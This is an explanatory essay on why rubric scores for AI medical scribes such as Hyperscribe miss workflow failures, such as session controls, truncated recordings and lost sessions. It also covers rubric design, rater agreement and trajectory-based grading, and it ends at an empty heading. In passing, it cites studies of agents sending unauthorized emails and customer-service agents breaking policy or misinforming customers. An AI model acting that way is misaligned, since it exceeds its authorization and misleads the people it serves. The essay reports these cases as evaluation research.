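# Why rubric scores of clinical AI miss workflow problems that users experience

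## Rubrics, AI scribes and sessions of use

Developers and researchers often give medical AI tools a percentage score using a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria that a grader checks against the text a tool has produced. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports a median score of about 95% for later versions of Hyperscribe, a tool that listens to medical visits and drafts the documentation. The paper also quotes a clinician who could not stop a paused recording without first resuming it, a problem the score does not reflect because the rubric is applied only to the tool's text.

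### Scribes and the records they write into

Hyperscribe is an ambient scribe, a tool that records a clinical visit and drafts the note from the conversation. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of the Cleveland Clinic's introduction of such a tool, describes how these tools usually work. With consent, the scribe records in the background while doctor and patient talk. A large language model (software that generates text, of the kind behind ChatGPT) turns the recording into a formatted draft, which the clinician reviews, edits and signs. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists other functions that some products may have, including producing referral letters, clinical codes and suggested follow-up tasks.

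The draft has to end up in the electronic health record (EHR), the software clinicians use to keep patients' charts, document care and place orders. Until it is there, the note is not much use to the next clinician. The US government's page *Electronic Health Records and Their Benefits* calls an EHR a digital version of the paper chart and says it typically includes diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and billing information.

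Clinicians have driven much of the demand because they want relief from paperwork. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, *physician ai sentiment report*, over 80% of responding physicians used AI professionally, double the share in 2023. Most of that use was for documentation and summaries.

### Why health systems turned to rubrics

Having doctors read AI drafts to check their quality is slow and expensive. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) looked for a faster way to check AI summaries of patient records, starting with a nine-item questionnaire that took clinicians ten minutes per summary. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) paid $9.17 per response to have clinicians grade answers to questions from Rwandan community health workers. The same model can also give a safe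 answer today and an unsafe one later, so somebody has to keep checking after launch.

Hyperscribe's developers compared seven versions of it on 823 test cases, with ten notes per case for each version, or roughly 57,600 notes. Reading every note once, at ten minutes each, would take about 9,600 hours, though this is a rough figure because the ten minutes applied to record summaries, not visit notes. Shah and colleagues instead had twenty clinicians spend 919 hours, including training, setting out what a good note for each case should contain. A language model then graded the notes. The computing for producing and grading all the notes cost about $25,000.

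Cheaper automatic measures already existed. Some count the words a text shares with a reference answer, but Croxford and colleagues had found in earlier work that these measures agree poorly with human judgement in medicine. They are also not very sensitive to whether a statement is true. A rubric puts the expert's expectations in writing so that a machine can apply them repeatedly.

Rubric scores interest buyers as well as engineers. Vals AI runs a benchmark of 100 rubrics for AI-written visit notes, which it presents as a way for health organizations to compare scribes when they have few others. Hospital governance bodies may also consult automated scores when choosing a model, according to *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*. Some of the people relying on these scores will therefore never have seen the criteria behind them.

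### How the score works

The thing under judgement is the output, meaning the text or chart entry that the AI tool produces. In Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, the companion paper on Hyperscribe's rubrics, a rubric is a set of pairs, each made up of a criterion and a weight. The criterion is a plain sentence beginning "Reward for", and the weight is a positive whole number that reflects clinical importance. The grader is the person or language model that decides how far the output meets each criterion, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). If *w* stands for a weight and *s* for the grader's satisfaction value, the score for a rubric with *k* criteria is

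Score = 100 × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Dividing by the sum of the weights puts every rubric on the same scale of 0 to 100%, however many criteria it has.

A sample conversation in Canvas Medical's *How to speak to Hyperscribe* will do for an example. A patient describes three or four days of sharp pain on the lower right side of the stomach, worse on moving. He felt nauseous the day before, has not vomited, and measured a temperature of 100.5°F that morning. Suppose the scribe's draft gets the pain and the fever right, leaves out the nausea and the absence of vomiting, and repeats nothing from the existing chart. With illustrative criteria, weights and grades, the sum looks like this:

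| Criterion | Weight | Satisfaction | Weight × satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for recording the site, duration and character of the pain | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Reward for covering all the clinically relevant facts in the transcript | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Reward for not repeating information already in the chart | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | | 8.5 |

The score is 100 × 8.5 / 10, or 85%. If the draft had failed the criterion on pain and earned the same marks otherwise, it would have scored 35%, so the score depends a good deal on who sets the weights. The last two criteria were included because the Hyperscribe team required every rubric to address completeness and repetition. Clinicians were otherwise free to write the rubrics as they chose, and they wrote from one to fifteen criteria, with a median of five.

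A case-specific rubric is written for one patient encounter and can't be used for any other. A fixed questionnaire, like the one Croxford and colleagues used, applies the same criteria to every summary, such as whether it is accurate, thorough and succinct. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health-related answers, also uses criteria written for each case. The argument for case-specific criteria is that what belongs in a note depends on the patient's history, the specialty and the kind of visit, and even experts looking at the same encounter may disagree. However, someone has to write a new rubric for every case.

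Either a clinician or a language model can write a rubric, and either can grade with it. Shah and colleagues expect the highest validity when clinicians do both, but expert review must then be paid for again with every new version of the product. In their main method, clinicians write the rubrics and a model grades, so each rubric takes up an expert's time only once. Using models for both tasks is far cheaper still, since a clinician's rubric cost about $29.50 and a model's about $0.02. They see little point in having a model write the criteria and a clinician apply them, because that spends expensive clinician time on the less valuable task.

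They also instructed the model that wrote rubrics to focus on documentation fidelity rather than the quality of the medical care, because Hyperscribe documents visits and does not diagnose. Documentation fidelity means how accurately the note captures what the speakers said or implied, with relevant context from the chart. That focus seems fair for a scribe, but a high score from such a rubric is no evidence that the treatment plan was sensible.

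Model graders are fast, but they may not grade as clinicians would. The best one in the study by Croxford and colleagues took 22 seconds and cost about five cents per evaluation. Williams and colleagues tried five models on the Rwandan answers, using simple prompts and no extra training. The model closest to the clinicians matched them on only four of eleven criteria, and none of the five detected the demographic bias that local clinicians saw in some responses. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) instead trains a grader, PrecepTron, on physicians' own scores. A scoping review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), describes these graders as useful for checking more output than experts could read, and does not propose that they replace clinicians.

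### Hyperscribe, from audio to chart

Canvas Medical, a San Francisco company that makes an EHR, launched Hyperscribe as an open-source product in March 2025 (Sohail, 2025, *Canvas Medical Launches Hyperscribe, an Open Source AI Copilot for Clinicians*). It is an unusually useful case because its developers have published rubric scores, users' comments and technical records for the same tool. They have a stake in the results, since several of the authors work for Canvas and the company paid for the clinicians' work writing rubrics. All the results come from one scribe inside one EHR.

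Many AI scribes write one long note after the visit ends. Hyperscribe processes the audio in short chunks during the visit, and Shah and colleagues describe four stages for each chunk.

First, a speech-to-text service turns the audio into a transcript that labels each utterance with a time and the speaker's name or role. The end of the previous chunk is also included, so that a sentence split between chunks still makes sense.

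The transcript then becomes a list of instructions, each a single clinical intention matched to a type of entry that the EHR supports. In the stomach-pain conversation, the patient's account of his symptoms could become an instruction to add to the history of the present illness, and a doctor's request for a blood test would become a separate instruction.

At the third stage, the software converts each instruction into parameters, the fields that this type of entry needs. It also looks up standard codes for diagnoses, drugs and findings. Canvas gives the model basic demographics at this stage but withholds the patient's wider history, so that the model doesn't write old facts from the chart into today's visit.

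Only at the last stage does the full chart come in. The software turns the parameters into commands, which are structured updates to the patient's record. Canvas Medical's *Which commands does Hyperscribe support?* lists 34 of them, among them Diagnose, Prescription, LabOrder and Plan. Hyperscribe's output is therefore a set of proposed chart entries more than a single piece of prose. Later chunks can revise earlier entries, so a diagnosis that comes up at the end of a visit can change how the record presents symptoms from the beginning. (The companion paper speaks of five stages because it counts the logging of all these steps as one.)

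To test a version of the system, the team runs it on stored cases. Each case contains a transcript, the note as it stood when that stretch of conversation began, and the patient's history, including conditions, medications, allergies, operations and family history. Of the 823 cases, 736 came from real visits by 168 patients, and 87 were synthetic, added to cover situations that were rare in the real ones. The median transcript has 419 words. Many cases cover a single topic from a longer visit, so they are much smaller than a clinician's session with the tool.

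### What can go wrong in a session

A session is one use of the tool, from opening it to having the result in the patient's record. Canvas Medical's *Can I edit my note during my Hyperscribe session?* lists the recommended steps. The clinician loads a note template, presses Play, records the visit, pauses as needed and presses Stop. The clinician then waits for the display to change from "generating commands" to "ready for review", checks the commands, edits them and commits each one to the chart.

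People who write rubrics have in mind faults in the content of the output. The draft might say that the patient with stomach pain had vomited when he hadn't, leave out his fever, or pad the note with information already in the chart.

Other workflow problems concern session control, which means starting, pausing, resuming and stopping the tool, and knowing whether it is recording, paused or stopped. The rules differ between products and are easy to get wrong. In Hyperscribe, a user who has pressed Stop cannot add to the recording for that note, according to Canvas Medical's *How to start a Hyperscribe recording*. Microsoft's *Start your first recording (nursing)* describes a recorder that marks a recording as completed after it has been paused for 60 minutes, so a nurse who is called away for longer has to start a new one.

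A good draft can still disrupt the clinician's work if it arrives after the next patient has sat down or has to be copied by hand from a separate application. NHS England treats integration with the patient record as essential, partly because manual copying can introduce errors and disconnected documentation can lead to incorrect patient notes. It lists system unavailability, integration failures and data loss as technical risks alongside output errors, and counts a delayed output as a possible clinical hazard in itself.

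A workflow failure is a fault in how the tool fits the user's work, whatever the quality of the output. Examples include problems with session control, delays, lost recordings and manual copying. A workflow failure can also affect the content of a note. If a clinician presses Stop too early, the note will lack whatever the patient said afterwards, and to anyone reading the chart this will look like an ordinary omission by the scribe. Rewriting the model's instructions will not fix the problem, because the missing words were never recorded.

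## What a score computed from the finished note cannot register

A rubric score depends only on the finished note and the rubric, so it does not reflect how long the draft took to arrive, which buttons the clinician pressed or how many attempts the note took. Two sessions that end in the same note get the same score, even if one went smoothly and the other made the clinician late for the next patient.

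If two sessions produce the same note, they get the same score under the same rubric. A better rubric describes the note more accurately, but the two sessions still tie. A model grader may mark the same note slightly differently on a second reading. However, Shah and colleagues found no difference between repeat scores at least half the time, and any difference would be noise unrelated to the session. Showing the grader the transcript doesn't help if both sessions have the same transcript.

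Tests of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming agents, counts a run as "resolved" if the final code passes the tests. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 successful runs and classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", which reached working code through blind retries or repeated breakages, or without checking. It classed only 20.2% as direct and orderly. The exact shares depend on the paper's cutoffs, but the benchmark counted all of these runs as resolved. The share of lucky runs varied from 0.5% to 23.2% between models, and some models moved by as many as five places when the team ranked them by quality of process. A score based on results alone can therefore mislead someone judging one product or choosing between several.

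Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) make a similar point about customer service in *Beyond Task Completion*. A conversation that succeeds after 20 turns scores the same as one that succeeds after three, although the customer has done much more work.

### A missing path from paused to stopped

The clinician who could not stop a paused recording had this kind of problem. Suppose a simplified scribe has three states: recording, paused and stopped. Design A lets the user stop while recording or paused, and Design B lacks the path from paused to stopped.

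| Current state | Button | Next state | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Pause | Paused | Yes | Yes |
| Recording | Stop | Stopped | Yes | Yes |
| Paused | Resume | Recording | Yes | Yes |
| Paused | Stop | Stopped | Yes | No |

Suppose the doctor in the stomach-pain visit pauses the recording to take a phone call, and the visit ends without any more discussion. With Design A, the doctor presses Stop. With Design B, the doctor has to work out why Stop is unavailable, press Resume, wait for Stop to appear and press it, which adds a second or two of silence to the recording. Both transcripts contain the same words, so the scribe can write the same draft under both designs, and that draft scores 85%, as in the earlier example.

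A larger benchmark would not help. Clinicians can record any speech with Design B that they can record with Design A, but to finish from a pause they must first resume recording. If nobody speaks in that moment, the two designs can produce identical transcripts and notes, however many visits the test includes. The notes would sometimes differ by accident, for example if the resumed recording caught a stray remark, but the extra step is a nuisance every time someone finishes from a pause.

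A usability specialist could find the fault in minutes by looking at the interface. Jakob Nielsen's 1994 list of usability principles includes keeping users informed of what the system is doing and giving them a clearly marked way out of a state they don't want. Design B doesn't provide that way out. A display that looked the same whether the system was paused or recording would fail to keep users informed, but the notes could still be perfect if clinicians kept checking whether it was recording.

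Checking that a tool is working can take effort that may not show in the finished notes. *AnchorNote* (2026) studied an augmented-reality tool of the same name that turns speech into notes during group work. Participants liked not having to write, but they often spent the effort they saved on checking whether the tool had started, recorded and transcribed what they said. One described being "focused on the system rather than the prompt". The participants were not treating patients, so the study can't be used to estimate how much attention an AI scribe takes from a medical visit.

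Shah and colleagues, who developed Hyperscribe, describe the problems that led them to redesign its controls as "invisible to the rubric-based evaluation".

### Words missing from the transcript

Pressing Stop too early changes the note, but whether a rubric catches this depends on what the rubric's author has read. Hyperscribe's rubric authors worked from the transcript and the patient's history, and the compulsory completeness criterion compares the note with the transcript. If the recording ends early, the transcript is cut short too, so a note that omits the rest of the visit can still meet this criterion.

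Suppose the recording of the stomach-pain visit stops a few minutes early. The patient then mentions a new allergy to penicillin, and the doctor tells him to go to hospital if the pain gets worse. The draft faithfully covers everything that was recorded, so it scores 100% on the three criteria in the earlier rubric. Someone who had heard the whole visit might add a fourth criterion, with a weight of 5, for the allergy and the advice. The same draft would get nothing for that criterion and perhaps half marks for completeness, giving 100 × (5 + 1.5 + 2 + 0) / 15, or about 57%.

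The loss would be hard to spot in Canvas's test cases. Many cover only part of a visit, so a transcript that ends before the goodbye is normal. Detecting the loss requires a record of the visit that does not depend on the scribe, such as a second recording, an observer's account or the clinician's memory soon afterwards.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, playing audio to two and sending transcripts to the third. This gave them an independent record of each consultation, so they could check the note against the full consultation even if the product had captured only part of it. But the audit doesn't measure how often clinicians stop a recording early, because no clinician was operating the scribes.

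### Sessions that yield no note

If a session produces no note, the grader has nothing to score. Suppose clinicians start 100 sessions, eight recordings disappear, and the notes from the other 92 sessions average 95%. The reported score is 95%. Counting the lost sessions as zero multiplies that average by the share of sessions that produced a note, 92%, and lowers the score to 87.4%.

Scoring a lost session as zero is only a convention. A doctor who notices the failure at once may lose little, while one who discovers it at the end of the day has to reconstruct the visit from memory and may wish they had never used the tool. It seems better to report the loss rate next to the score than to argue about the right penalty. A median, which the Hyperscribe papers report, would hide the problem even if lost sessions counted as zero, because adding eight zeros to 92 scores moves the middle of the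 ranking down by only four places.

The 92 surviving notes may also have a higher average score than the scribe would have achieved on all 100 visits. This will happen if long visits are both more likely to fail and harder to document.

For one of the consultations in their audit, Fox and colleagues had a note from only one of the three products. They treated the other two notes as missing data and counted them neither for nor against the scribes, because they did not regard the gap as a product failure. Leaving out missing notes is reasonable when the aim is to study errors in the notes, but a clinic that applied the same rule to its own sessions would remove some of its worst sessions from the results.

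The only figures on failed attempts for Hyperscribe come from benchmark runs. Shah and colleagues report that 6.6% of attempts to generate a note met at least one error, and that automatic retries brought the completion rate to 99.6%. Scoring the remaining 0.4% as zero would lower an average of 95% by only about 0.4 points. But these runs began with stored transcripts, so they could not lose a live recording.

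### Replayed cases have no user

Replaying stored cases lets researchers give identical visits to competing products or versions without putting patients at risk if a version turns out to be bad. But during a replay, no clinician is waiting for the draft, looking for a button or deciding to give up and type the note. A note that arrives after ten seconds gets the same rubric score as an identical note that arrives after ten minutes. The testing computer can time the delay, but whether the delay matters depends on when the clinician needs the note.

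Developers could have a language model play the clinician, as some tests of customer-service agents have one play the customer. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes research in which changing the model that played the customer shifted an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. The simulated customers were also more polite than real people and asked more questions. A patient, polite simulated doctor might keep pressing Resume and then Stop, so it would be a poor guide to when a real doctor running 40 minutes late would abandon the tool.

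### Note quality and tool quality

A score of 95% can still be correct. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains that, in measurement theory, validity is a property of how a score is interpreted and used. The same score can therefore be good evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another.

The psychologist Samuel Messick used the term *construct under-representation* for a test that leaves out part of its construct, the attribute it is meant to measure. If the construct is documentation fidelity, the rubric does not need to cover session control. But if a hospital reads the score as a measure of how good the scribe is, the construct includes much of the clinician's experience, and the rubric under-represents it.

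Another theorist, Michael Kane, treated validation as a chain of inferences. For a scribe, the chain would run from some notes to a score, from the score to likely results on similar cases, from those results to performance in real clinics, and from that performance to a decision such as a purchase. Adding test cases can make the estimate for similar cases more secure, but it does little to support the inference to real clinics if all the cases are replayed transcripts.

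*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically leaving out parts of what it is meant to measure. Repeat scores for Hyperscribe agree closely, which helps when comparing versions but does not show whether clinicians can stop a recording.

The problem is common in AI testing. Caban cites a review of 84 papers, of which 83% evaluated technical performance, 30% included human-centred evaluation and only 15% combined the two. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (2025) describes a general bias towards easily quantified measures over how people experience and adapt to a system.

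### Can better rubrics close the gap?

Bad workflow often shows up in the text eventually. A clinician who has to copy a note by hand may leave out a paragraph, and a grader could detect this if given the note as filed in the chart rather than the scribe's draft. Scoring the filed note is therefore better for detecting some faults, but the score alone would not show whether the recording, the model or the copying lost the paragraph. Hyperscribe's logs help its developers trace errors through the stages of processing, but only from the audio the system received onward.

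Scoring the filed note can also credit the tool with the clinician's work. If a conscientious clinician spends ten minutes repairing a poor draft, the repaired note will score well.

Another option is to write criteria about workflow. Canvas tried something like this when it asked clinicians to write rubrics covering clinical accuracy, the appropriateness of clinical actions, safety and "workflow alignment". But the clinicians wrote them after comparing three to five finished notes for the same case, so they could address workflow only as far as it was visible in a note. Their criteria might cover whether a blood test appears as an order or is buried in a paragraph, which is useful because a misplaced order makes work for somebody, but they don't cover the software's buttons.

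The acceptance test for these rubrics gave authors no reason to add criteria about anything outside the note. Each rubric had to score the note its author liked best above the one the author liked least in all three scoring runs. A grader with only the note could not judge a criterion such as "Reward for letting the user stop a paused recording". The grader would have to guess or give every note the same mark, which would not help separate the best note from the worst. Judging that criterion requires evidence from the session.

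### Grading the record of a session

The most promising response is to give the grader that evidence, which requires only a small change to the math. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) uses a weighted sum much like the Hyperscribe formula, but applies each criterion to an agent's whole trajectory, the step-by-step record of what it did, so two programming runs with the same result can receive different scores.

*NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) presents rubrics for agents that operate software through its on-screen interface. The rubrics cover what the agent accomplished and how it worked, including its efficiency, its side effects and whether a failure came from the agent or its environment. Identifying the source of a failure would also be valuable for a scribe, since the problem might lie in the network rather than the model.

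*PhysicianBench* (2026) checks agents working in an EHR at 670 points across 100 tasks, including whether they retrieved the necessary data before writing. This comes closer to evaluating a clinical session than scoring a finished note does, but the checkpoints track the agent's work rather than a doctor's experience of using it. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) describes tests of EHR agents in general as focused on correct answers, successful execution and completing predefined tasks.

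A useful record for a scribe would have to include each button press and its time, each change of state, each wait, and the point at which the user left. If a visit ended during a pause, the log would show only Stop with Design A, but Resume and then Stop two seconds later with Design B. A score computed from the record could therefore distinguish the designs even though the notes are identical. Cao and colleagues count a customer's turns in a conversation as a measure of burden. A scribe's developers could similarly count the actions a clinician takes between the end of the visit and signing the note.

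Detecting workflow problems requires logging that many benchmarks of finished notes don't have. When the record is incomplete, a grader should be able to decline to answer, because it could otherwise mistake a missing entry for a sign that the session went smoothly. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) allows this when the saved record lacks enough evidence to judge a checklist item.

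More evidence does not guarantee better grading. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents working on office tasks and other jobs. The team wrote rules against certain actions, such as emailing someone the task had not authorized, and used software to check the agents' records for violations. The software found 27. A language model missed 12 of them, even though it had read the full transcript, including every tool call, and the code for the checks. When it also had the complete server logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms in 50 clean runs. Human reviewers who did not know which method had flagged a case agreed with the software on all 12.

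So most of the benefit came from stating the rule in advance and running it mechanically. The count of 27 also includes only violations of rules somebody had written, so the experiment does not measure how many unanticipated faults both methods missed. For the scribe, a rule could flag every Resume followed by Stop within five seconds. It would catch the missing path, but it would also flag a few clinicians who had changed their minds. Someone has to suspect the problem before writing the rule, and by then it may be easier to fix the button. The rule would still be useful for tracking how often the problem occurs and whether a later version brings it back.

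Language models can reduce the work of writing such checks for many tasks. *ClawTrack* (2026) has 12,541 rubric items for judging how agents work, too many to write by hand. Experts wrote rubrics for 40 tasks, a model turned these into a method for generating more, and people reviewed the results. All of the items could still miss a frustration that neither the experts nor the model thought of.

Process checks can find serious hidden failures, but they can also find many faults that users don't care about. Cao and colleagues found that 27–78% of the successes reported for three customer-service agents included violations, such as breaking company policy or giving the customer wrong information, though a language model made most of these judgements. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), the most common breach was sending the customer a message and calling a software tool in the same step. It occurred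 in 128 of 140 records from Claude, and most customers would never notice it. Someone has to decide which departures from procedure matter, and for a scribe that means asking clinicians.

Even a detailed log can omit what made a session unpleasant. A doctor who keeps glancing at the screen to make sure the scribe is recording may produce the same log as a doctor who trusts it. If a doctor has stopped using the scribe, there is no session to grade.

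## How well rubrics reproduce clinicians' judgement of notes

Developers write rubrics to judge the text of a note, and researchers can compare the scores with clinicians' judgements of the same notes. This comparison is difficult because clinicians often disagree with each other.

### Fixed questionnaires

The best-known questionnaire for rating clinical notes is the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), which dates from 2012. A reader scores a note from 1 to 5 on each of nine qualities: whether it is up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct, synthesized (showing that the author understood the patient's condition) and internally consistent. Totals range from 9 to 45. During the questionnaire's development, physicians who used it to score hospital notes agreed well with one another.

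The PDQI-9 did much worse in a Melbourne emergency department. Walker, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *The 9-Item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) score is not useful*, had two members of staff rate each of 217 notes, about half of which came from doctors working with a human scribe. The correlation between the two raters' totals was 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the totals rose and fell together exactly. One note got 18 points from one rater and 41 from the other. All nine raters also scored four notes that the team had picked as examples of good and poor quality, and the scores did not separate the good notes from the poor ones.

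The raters had no training in the questionnaire and spent about three minutes on each note, with only that consultation to go on. The physicians who tested the questionnaire during development took seven to ten minutes and could read whole patient histories, so training, more time and fuller records might have helped the raters. But training wouldn't solve a problem raised by one rater, who gave every note a 4 for accuracy and said that nobody can judge a note's accuracy without having been at the consultation.

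Walker and colleagues also asked whether the rater could manage the patient from the note if the doctor were away. The two raters gave the same answer for 88% of notes, but they would have agreed on about 86% by chance, because they said yes to more than nine notes in ten.

To allow for agreement by chance, researchers often report kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance alone would produce. In *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, two groups of evaluators applied a modified PDQI-9 to an AI scribe's notes. They gave identical marks for internal consistency 87% of the time, yet kappa was slightly below zero. One would expect this if nearly every note got a 4 or a 5, because the evaluators would usually match without agreeing about which notes were better. Statisticians call it a ceiling effect when scores are so close to the top of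 a scale that they barely distinguish one note from another. Agreement was also slight in *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, where pairs of doctors used PDQI-9 items to rate AI summaries of 31 calls. They gave the same mark 62% of the time, and the average kappa was 0.19.

Researchers still use the questionnaire for AI scribes. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* uses it because it suits many specialties, while acknowledging that it does not check whether particular parts of a note are present. HealthDay's *ACP Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* reports that 30 raters used a modified version to score notes from 11 AI scribes and 18 people, without knowing which was which. The AI notes scored lower, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality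 medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Averaging over many raters can reveal a difference between groups of notes even if any two raters disagree about a single note, but it is less help to a developer who wants to know what is wrong with a particular note.

### How Canvas selected its rubrics

Case-specific rubrics should make disagreement less likely, because a criterion like "Reward for recording the fever" depends less on taste than one like "thorough". The largest test of these rubrics on visit notes is Canvas's, which involved 20 clinicians and 823 cases.

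Two clinicians worked separately on each case. Each picked the best and the worst of the three to five Hyperscribe notes on offer, which came from different models and prompts. The clinician then wrote criteria, starting either from a blank page or from a starter rubric that already had some criteria in it. Finally, a language model used the rubric to score the best and worst notes three times each, and Canvas accepted the rubric only if

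lowest score of the best note > highest score of the worst note.

Suppose the best note scores 86%, 90% and 91%, and the worst scores 60%, 71% and 84%. The rubric passes because the best note's lowest score, 86%, is higher than the worst note's highest, 84%. If one of the worst note's scores had been 87%, the rubric would have failed, even though the best note would still have been well ahead on average. The test therefore requires every score for the best note to exceed every score for the worst, but by any margin.

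Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 (53%) passed, and Canvas used 1,646 of those, two for each case. Some of the rubrics that failed may have been drafts that their writers later revised. A rubric could fail because its criteria were so vague that the model's scores were inconsistent, or because the notes were about equally good, which isn't a flaw in the rubric.

Every case needed two passing rubrics, which put some pressure on rubric authors to find a difference between notes. One told Shah and colleagues that scoring some notes felt like finding "a distinction without a difference" to satisfy the system. Authors can easily exaggerate a small difference by changing the weights. If two drafts of the stomach-pain note differ only in whether they mention nausea, and that criterion has a weight of 2 out of 10, their scores differ by 20 points. Raising the weight to 12 makes the total 20 and the difference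 60 points. The rubric is then more likely to pass, even if nobody thinks nausea is that important.

The selection process also affects the cost per rubric. Shah and colleagues valued the clinicians' time at $100 an hour and divided the total by the number of accepted rubrics (3,108 in this calculation), which gave $29.50 per clinician's rubric. Dividing the same total by the 1,646 rubrics in use gives about $56. The model-written rubrics cost $0.02 each but did not have to pass the acceptance test, so the two prices are not directly comparable.

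### A gap of 83 points

With the accepted rubrics, the best note scored a median of 82.9 percentage points higher than the worst, and a mean of 68.5 points higher. The middle half of the gaps ran from 43 to 96 points. So the model applying a clinician's rubric generally reproduced that clinician's choice by a wide margin.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Canvas had already rejected the rubrics that failed to separate the two notes, so the calculation leaves them out. The rubric writers had also seen both notes before they wrote the criteria, so they could reward exactly what the better one contained. A more demanding test would score new notes with a finished rubric and check whether the scores rank them as the rubric's writer would.

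No note can score above 100%, so a gap of 83 points means the worst note scored 17% or less. This was true for about half of the rubrics. A rubric can therefore tell a good note from a nearly worthless one, but a health system choosing between two competent scribes needs a rubric that can detect smaller differences.

The scores were repeatable. When the model scored a note twice with the same clinician's rubric, the two scores differed by 1.5 points on average, and by 8 points or more for one note in twenty. With model-written rubrics, the average difference was 2 points. This repeatability rules out much of the random noise, but the model could still misread a criterion the same way every time. The acceptance test might not reveal such errors because it checks only which of two notes has the higher total score, and a model could mark several criteria wrongly and still rank the right note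 first.

### Seven versions of Hyperscribe

Canvas then used the rubrics to compare the seven versions of the product. Half of each version's notes came from OpenAI's models and half from Anthropic's.

| Version | Main change | Median score | Middle half of scores | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control baseline | Starting point | 84.0% | 54.2–90.0% | 33.1 |
| Next branch | Prompts and guardrails | 83.9% | 50.7–90.0% | 33.9 |
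| JSON schema | Format of the structured data | 83.6% | 50.0–89.9% | 33.8 |
| Hierarchical detection | Looking for instructions section by section | 83.3% | 58.5–89.0% | 30.9 |
| Model updates | Newer language models | 94.7% | 81.0–100% | 27.9 |
| Model switching | Smaller models for simpler steps | 94.8% | 81.0–100% | 28.3 |
| Prompt minimization | Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0–100% | 28.8 |

Across the first four versions, Canvas's engineers rewrote prompts and restructured data, but the median score moved by less than a point. It rose by about 11 points when they switched to newer models. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models can drive gains in quality, which seems right, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether the earlier engineering had no effect or helped in ways the criteria missed. Looking for instructions section by section did raise the lower quartile, the score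 that a quarter of notes fall below, from about 50% to 58.5%.

The last two versions show the value of rubrics. Using smaller models for the simpler steps cut computing costs by an estimated 20–30%, and the median score did not change. Canvas could check this across 823 cases for roughly $3,600 in computing costs per version, without asking a clinician to read anything. A clinic could not have compared the versions as evenly by collecting comments from busy doctors.

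The standard deviation in the table, which measures how widely scores spread around their average, stayed near 28 points even after most notes had moved above 80%. A spread that wide requires some very low scores. For example, if nine notes in ten scored 93% and the tenth scored zero, the standard deviation would be about 28. The standard deviation deserves more attention than the median of 95%, which doesn't reflect these low scores. Some of them may come from notes that missed one heavily weighted criterion, and others from notes that were bad overall. A doctor who uses the scribe for twenty visits a day would often see the bad notes.

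### Agreement between clinicians

Each case had two clinicians' rubrics, so Shah and colleagues could test whether both put the same ten notes in the same order. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares rankings pair by pair. Ten notes make 45 pairs. If *C* is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order and *D* the number they put in opposite orders, then, leaving ties aside,

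τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. A tau of 0.55 means that about 35 of the 45 pairs are in the same order in both rankings.

For the first four versions, the median tau between the two clinicians' rubrics was between 0.47 and 0.57. For the last three, it was between 0.38 and 0.43, equivalent to agreeing on about 31 or 32 pairs out of 45. The notes had improved by then, and a quarter or more of them scored 100%. The clinicians had not become less consistent, since their rubrics had not changed.

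This is the ceiling effect again. If ten notes range from 40% to 100%, two clinicians who weight the fever and the nausea slightly differently will still mostly agree on the order. When nearly all the notes score between 90% and 100%, the same small difference in weights can reverse the order of many pairs. The typical separation between notes fell from 17–24 points in the earlier versions to 8–9 in the later ones. Better products are therefore harder to rank, and a hospital comparing two good scribes on a saturated benchmark may learn little from scores of 95% and 94%.

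Agreement between a clinician's rubric and the model's rubric, by contrast, rose from 0.34–0.44, well below the agreement between clinicians, to 0.42–0.46, level with it or slightly above. Shah and colleagues argue that the ceiling effect would have lowered both kinds of agreement, so the model's rubrics must have got better at ranking notes as clinicians would. But the study used one model-written rubric per case, all from OpenAI's o3, and applied the same rubrics to every version, so the rubrics themselves cannot have improved. Something about the newer notes must have led the model's and clinicians' rubrics to rank them more similarly, but it isn't clear from the figures what that was.

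The analysis measured "clinician agreement" indirectly. A language model applied each clinician's criteria to the ten notes, and the tau values compare the resulting rankings. No clinician ranked the notes for this analysis. The paper also acknowledges that two rubrics can produce the same ranking for different reasons. The finding supports using cheap model-written rubrics to look for regressions between versions, but it gives much less support to replacing clinicians in deciding what a good note contains.

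### What clinicians found hard to write down

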